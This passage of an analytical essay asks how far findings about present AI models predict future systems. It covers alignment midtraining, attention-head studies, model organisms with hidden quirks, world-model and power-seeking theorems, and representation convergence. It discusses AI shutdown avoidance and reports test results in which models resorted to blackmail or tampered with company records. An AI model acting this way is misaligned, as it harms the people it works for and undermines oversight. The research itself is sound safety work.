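OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to fill some of these gaps. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, leaving out safety training because it might have hidden the effect.

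On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In tests based on conversations, the copy given examples of good behaviour and the copy given examples of bad behaviour mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy given neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. On one measure of concern for human well-being, the copy given bad examples scored highest.

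OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It tried one set of documents, added late in training, and says it may have used too few. All three copies had also read ordinary web text about AI during pretraining, so the experiment cannot show what would happen without that text. What models read about AI seems to affect how they answer questions much like the ones they read about, but a large amount of reinforcement learning may outweigh that effect. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a future system that keeps this shared cause will also show its effect.

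Developers could also easily change this cause. Tice and colleagues obtained much of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of training, or even the last hundredth. A developer could therefore alter what a finished pretrained model has learned about AI without retraining it from scratch.

### Which differences matter inside a model

Trott's study of Pythia varied two possible causes, the random seed and the size of the model. He tracked attention heads that focus on the token just before the current one. Such heads are useful to any model that predicts text, so next-token prediction is a plausible cause of them.

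His 36 models, nine seeds at each of four sizes, had between 14 million and 410 million weights. At 16 points in training, he gave each model the same ten stories and measured the average share of attention that each head paid to the previous token. For a text of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is:

*R_h* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *A_h*(*i*, *i* − 1), added up from *i* = 2 to *n*

Here *A_h*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to the previous token when it processes token *i*. The sum begins at the second token because the first has no previous token.

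The highest score in each model followed nearly the same path through training, whatever the seed. Trott found that these paths had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others.

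All 36 models learned from the same data by predicting the next token, so the study can't show whether the heads would form at the same time, or at all, in a system trained differently. Trott also measured only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

His results fit a wider pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the method a network uses for a task stays fairly constant as the network trains or grows, while the components that carry it out change. It is therefore safer to predict that a future language model will have some way of tracking the previous token than to predict where in the model it will be.

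In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied the training method instead. In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given some odd or undesirable behaviour to study it. They often use such models to test whether tools that examine a network's internal activity can uncover hidden behaviour. The tools had done well in these tests, but most of the models came from a few similar training methods.

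Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models, starting from two small open ones. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods in all. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If the tools respond only to the quirk, they should have worked about equally well on all the models.

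An AI investigator tried to identify quirks that researchers had trained into language models. One of its tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. With the oracle, the investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's ordinary preference training, as might happen by accident in a real system. The investigator identified the quirk in only 16% of tests on further models trained to imitate the answers of the first set. Which training methods made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the starting model.

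The researchers also retrained the models that had one of the quirks, false beliefs about baking cakes, with their data in a different order, and the results changed very little. Many such reruns would have agreed closely, making the tools look more dependable than they are. The models were tiny by current standards, and the quirks were nothing like deception, so the exact percentages may not apply to leading systems. But the comparison shows that models can behave alike and still differ internally in ways that determine whether a safety tool works.

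### Choosing the next model to test

These experiments suggest that researchers should next test a model trained differently from the first ten. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that human raters cause flattery and that any system that serves people learns to flatter. Testing an eleventh model trained with human raters can't help her choose between these explanations, because she would expect it to flatter either way.

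Suppose researchers retrain one of the ten systems and change only the raters, replacing them with a check on whether the answers are true. If raters cause the flattery, the new version might have a 1 in 10 chance of flattering. If every system that serves people learns to flatter, the new version certainly will. The odds become 10 to 1 against the rater explanation if the new version flatters, and the general explanation is false as it stands if it doesn't. Schupbach would call this eliminating a rival explanation.

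Testing an unusual model from another company can also rule out an explanation, but the result is harder to interpret. If that model doesn't flatter users, the reason could be its raters, its data or its architecture. Comparing two models that differ in only one respect avoids this problem, and training each with a few random seeds is enough to check that the difference in behavior isn't chance.

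Such pairs can require a lot of computing, since each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on a single advanced chip. Small models need less, but OpenAI's follow-up shows that a result may fade after the later stages of training, so the pairs should go through those stages too. Even so, researchers who can train ten more models would learn more about future systems from five pairs that each remove one suspected cause than from ten models built in the usual way.

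## Results that would hold for any capable system

The fourth linking assumption is that every sufficiently capable system must have a certain property, whether or not it is a transformer, learned from human text or had human raters. If this is true, a forecaster can expect the property even in a system from far outside the sampled region. Supporters of the assumption offer either a mathematical proof that capable systems must have the property, or evidence that models become more alike as they improve.

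### A theorem about world models

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model, a way of predicting what its actions will lead to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can do without one by reacting directly to the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model.

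The assumed world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such lists. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the length of its longest list. An agent is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and picks an action, regardless of how it was built.

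An agent counts as capable if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. With *δ* at 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 64% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time. The theorem says that anyone who can see what such an agent does when given various goals can work out how its world behaves. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and *P̂* the estimate calculated from the agent's choices. Then:

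|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is one half and the agent is perfect at goals of depth 51, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, and at depth 5,001 it is within 0.01. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If *P* is 0.01, the possible error at depth 51 is 0.02, so even a perfect agent at that depth might have learned nothing about an event that happens once in a hundred tries.

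The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button turns on a light. We tell the agent to press the button 100 times, but first to take action A if it bets that the light will come on at most 30 times, or action B if it bets on more than 30. It succeeds if its bet is right. The agent can't influence the light in any other way, so its best strategy is to bet on the likelier result, and its first action shows which result that is. We then repeat this with other thresholds. If the agent switches from B to A at around 40, the light comes on about 40% of the time. An agent that often bet wrongly when one result was much likelier would not count as capable.

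Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. For agents that plan further ahead, they showed that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but they acknowledge that this does not show the agent uses it to plan.

Their proof assumes that the agent never acts at random, which excludes language models as people normally use them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and the assumption that the agent can see everything. The new proof covers an agent that acts at random only if the agent achieves more than half of the best possible success rate. The estimate is less accurate, but its error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

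### Checking the assumptions

A forecaster who relies on a theorem does not need a sample of models, because the theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, including one that nobody has built yet. She still has to extrapolate when judging whether a future system will meet those assumptions.

Judging whether a future system will be capable in the theorem's sense is sometimes easier than judging whether it will resemble present models. Customers want AI agents that can carry out long series of tasks, so developers are trying to build systems that are capable in roughly that sense. If they fail, there may be less need for the forecast. But the theorem assumes a world with fixed probabilities, whereas people and companies change their behavior in response to what an AI does. A future system might also be excellent at mathematics but very bad at errands, and so not be capable across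 the range of goals that the theorem requires.

The theorem applies to many systems partly because it implies little about each one. For example, a system that predicts exactly how a user will react to praise could use that prediction to flatter the user or to avoid flattering them, and it would satisfy the theorem either way.

Agreement among present models can't make a theorem more certain, because the proof doesn't depend on testing them. But it can help to show whether the conclusion still holds when real systems break the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tried this with agents trained in a small random world of 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Their average performance was good, however, and the researchers could still recover an accurate world model, which improved with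 depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from small agents of one kind, so extending it to very different systems brings back the problem of inferring what future systems will be like from present ones.

A counterexample would also be useful. If researchers could not recover a world model from a highly capable agent's choices, the theorem would still be true, but they would know that at least one of its assumptions was false for that agent.

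### A theorem about seeking power

The best-known theorem about how capable systems would behave is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible, and a state's power is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different goals. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

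Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off or go on to one of four rooms and stay there. If we give each of the five outcomes a random value, shutdown is best in only one case in five. In the other four, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. This kind of counting works because the symmetry condition requires one choice to offer a copy of everything the other offers, and more.

An optimal agent doesn't necessarily seek power, as a small example in an appendix to the paper shows. Goals are again random, and one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal for only a third of the goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, someone at an airport can reach more places than someone in a café, but going to the airport doesn't help someone who wants coffee. Turner repeated the example in his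 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner himself raised one of several objections to using the theorem to forecast what trained systems will do. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and the resulting network need not pursue reward at all, let alone optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had by then extended the theorem to many decision-makers that are not optimal, as long as changing one of their settings can redirect them to a wide enough range of outcomes. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to show that trained networks meet that condition.

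Another objection is that developers do not choose goals at random. The theorem is about how many goals favour avoiding shutdown, but a system trained to accept shutdown may end up with one of the few that favour accepting it. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár replied in 2023 with a proof that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming it learns one of the goals consistent with its rewards in training. Many of those goals still favour staying on. How much this tells us about a real system depends on which of those goals training tends to produce, which nobody knows well.

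The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the robot could be off in any of ten places and we count each separately, ten of the 14 outcomes involve shutdown, and shutdown is now the best way to meet most random goals. Choosing how to describe outcomes therefore raises the same problem as choosing coordinates for design space.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered the question more generally in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with random desires would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open. But he did not find a tendency towards the other common strategies people worry about, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks the tendencies he did find only weakly support forecasts of catastrophe.

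Nearly all models in Anthropic's 2025 test resorted to blackmail, as the theorem might lead one to expect, but this adds little support for applying the theorem to trained systems. Anthropic traced the behavior mainly to pretraining, so the models may have been imitating text instead of planning for a goal. Later Claude models stopped blackmailing, but this doesn't refute the theorem, which allows for exceptions.

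### The same parts in different networks

Without a theorem, someone could still argue from observation that capable systems become alike. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea they called universality. A feature is something a network detects, and a circuit is a group of connected features that does some job. They had found units that detect curves, for example, in several image networks, but they presented universality as speculative.

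The strength of this claim depends on what "similar" means. Trott lists five ways in which parts of two language models could correspond: they could do the same job, sit in similar places, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. He thinks induction heads are a promising case. These components look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow it again. Induction heads in models of various sizes correspond in at least four of the five ways.

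Trott points out that an induction head is an obvious solution to the problem of predicting text. That is a good reason to expect induction heads in later language models, but a much weaker reason to expect them in a system that never learns to predict sequences.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows, and the researchers think networks trained on either are recovering a model of the reality behind them.

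A network represents each picture or piece of text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for things it treats as similar. The numbers mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compare which items have similar lists in each network. Their test uses 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For a picture of a lighthouse, they find the ten pictures whose lists are most similar to the lighthouse's in a vision model. They then do the same for its caption in a language model that is given only the captions. If three of the ten captions belong to pictures in the vision model's ten, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all the pictures, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

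Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had representations more alike than those that did badly.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect AI models to represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. A model that has to do more tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because fewer work for every task. A larger network can form more representations, so it is more likely to find the best one, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the paper suggests that this tendency gets stronger as networks grow.

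The first two reasons could apply to almost any capable system, but they assume that one representation is best for a wide range of purposes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so a system that learned only from touch could not form the same representation as one that learned from photographs. The third reason depends on a feature of deep networks that other kinds of system might lack.

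### Correcting the measurements

Similarity scores can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with what models have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger models represent each example with a longer list of numbers, and on many measures long lists look similar by chance when there are few examples to compare. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers make a high score by chance more likely.

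Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that the pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the whole comparison many times. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is chance. They took as their threshold, *t*, a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons beat, then rescaled the real score, *s*:

corrected score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*

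If a pair of models scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, for example, the corrected score is 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one common measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

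*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distinction is misplaced, because the two measures differ in more than one way. The measure of overall arrangement depends on distances, while the neighbour measure depends only on which items are near. The paper therefore introduces an overall measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all 1,024 items into one network with the smallest total link length, then counts the links that two models share. This score also rose with model size, even after correction. But when the models also had to agree closely about distances, only about 6% of the similarity remained on either measure, and the rise with size largely flattened out. The paper recognises that a stricter test was bound to lower the scores, so the flattening is the more important result. Larger models increasingly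 agree about which things are related, but this trend is much weaker for how closely those things are related.

### Larger collections and newer models

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement is also coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

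When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the score stayed steady as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore agree about broad categories but not about the details within them. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that the disagreement isn't just due to captions leaving things out.

Koepke and colleagues also tested the original trend on newer, stronger language models. Using the models from the 2024 study, they fitted a line relating a language model's ability to its similarity to a vision model, then used that line to predict the newer models' similarity. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average. When they measured ability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, *R*² was between −1.75 and −0.58,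 so the old trend predicted worse than that guess. With two measures closer to predicting text, *R*² was 0.30 and 0.49, but many recent models score near the top of those tests, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that Wikipedia's short, untidy captions were hiding the trend. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model, using several sets of captions. Language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to be more similar to the vision model. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clarity seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test had no significant correlation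 with similarity.

This result restores some support for the hypothesis, but it contradicts Koepke and colleagues less than it seems to. A correlation across old and new models can be strong even if the new ones fall below the trend set by the old ones, and forecasting requires that trend to continue. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their result concerns coarse agreement. Even with good captions, vision and language models scored only a little above 0.3, compared with around 0.5 for two models of the same type.

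Similarity also depends on how a model is trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies a method that trains a network to predict its representation of one view of something from another view. A text model trained this way on 21.6 million samples became as similar to vision models as one trained by next-token prediction on 900 million, about 42 times as many. A formula based on the quality and number of training examples predicted the similarity of 85 other models before they were trained.

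The type of data matters too. If two models represent the world in the same way, we should be able to match pictures to text without any examples of matching pairs. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five datasets. The matching worked on one, a set of everyday photographs, and failed on the other four, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. The information that the medical images shared with their text was a small part of the variation in the images, so it was harder to find.

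Some philosophers doubt that more measurement of this kind could establish the full hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation between a network's activity and something in the world doesn't settle what the activity represents. Activity that appears whenever a network sees a cat might represent cats, furry animals, or the sort of picture people like to post online. Two networks could share that activity without having recovered the same reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations built from different kinds of data are alike, but finds no good reason to think they are approaching a single underlying truth. A forecaster who only wants to know whether the next model will group things the same way can set that dispute aside.

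### Why a rise is better evidence than a level

Ten models that are all equally similar to one another would fit the regional and universal hypotheses equally well. Finding that models become more similar as they improve would be more informative, because the universal hypothesis predicts this and the regional one may not.

In the earlier calculation, the odds for the universal hypothesis stayed at 2 to 3 however many models agreed. Suppose instead that the property is a way of grouping things, and that models come closer to it as they improve. If this trend is three times as likely under the universal hypothesis as under the alternative, the odds rise to 2 to 1.

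The factor of three is made up, and the true factor could be much closer to one. Better models also learn their training data more thoroughly, so models with similar data would become more alike even without any other cause. Comparing vision models with language models helps because many of the vision models had never seen any text, which makes the sample more varied than most samples of language models. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things.

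The rise is also a trend among existing models, and it can level off. The newest language models already fall short of the original trend on some measures. All the models in these studies are neural networks trained by gradient descent on large collections of data that people put together. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a system that learns by trial and error in a simulated world, without photographs or text, would group things as present models do.

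### Shared knowledge and different goals

Even if all AI systems came to represent the world in the same way, they might still behave differently, because they could have different goals. Two chess players, for example, can understand a position in exactly the same way while each tries to beat the other.

Tests of present models show how far conduct can vary among capable systems. In the scenario about a failing company's records, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever did. Nobody has measured how similar these two models' representations are, but both are strong language models, so their representations are probably fairly similar if the Platonic hypothesis is right. Similar representations may therefore not lead to similar conduct. Similar conduct doesn't require similar representations either, as Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks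 did the same job although their internal representations did not match.

Some people expect conduct to converge. If there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would discover and be moved by, highly capable systems might all come to behave well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The evidence about representations doesn't count against his argument, since it concerns how models group pictures and captions. Someone could cite the power-seeking theorem to argue that capable systems will behave badly, but the theorem averages over goals, and training doesn't pick a system's goals at random. That forecast therefore also depends on which goals training gives it.

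Convergence in representation would still be useful to AI safety researchers. If later systems represent deception in roughly the way present ones do, a tool that detects it in one model might need only small changes to work in the next. The coarse agreement found so far may not be enough, because the tool would have to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake or a story about a liar.
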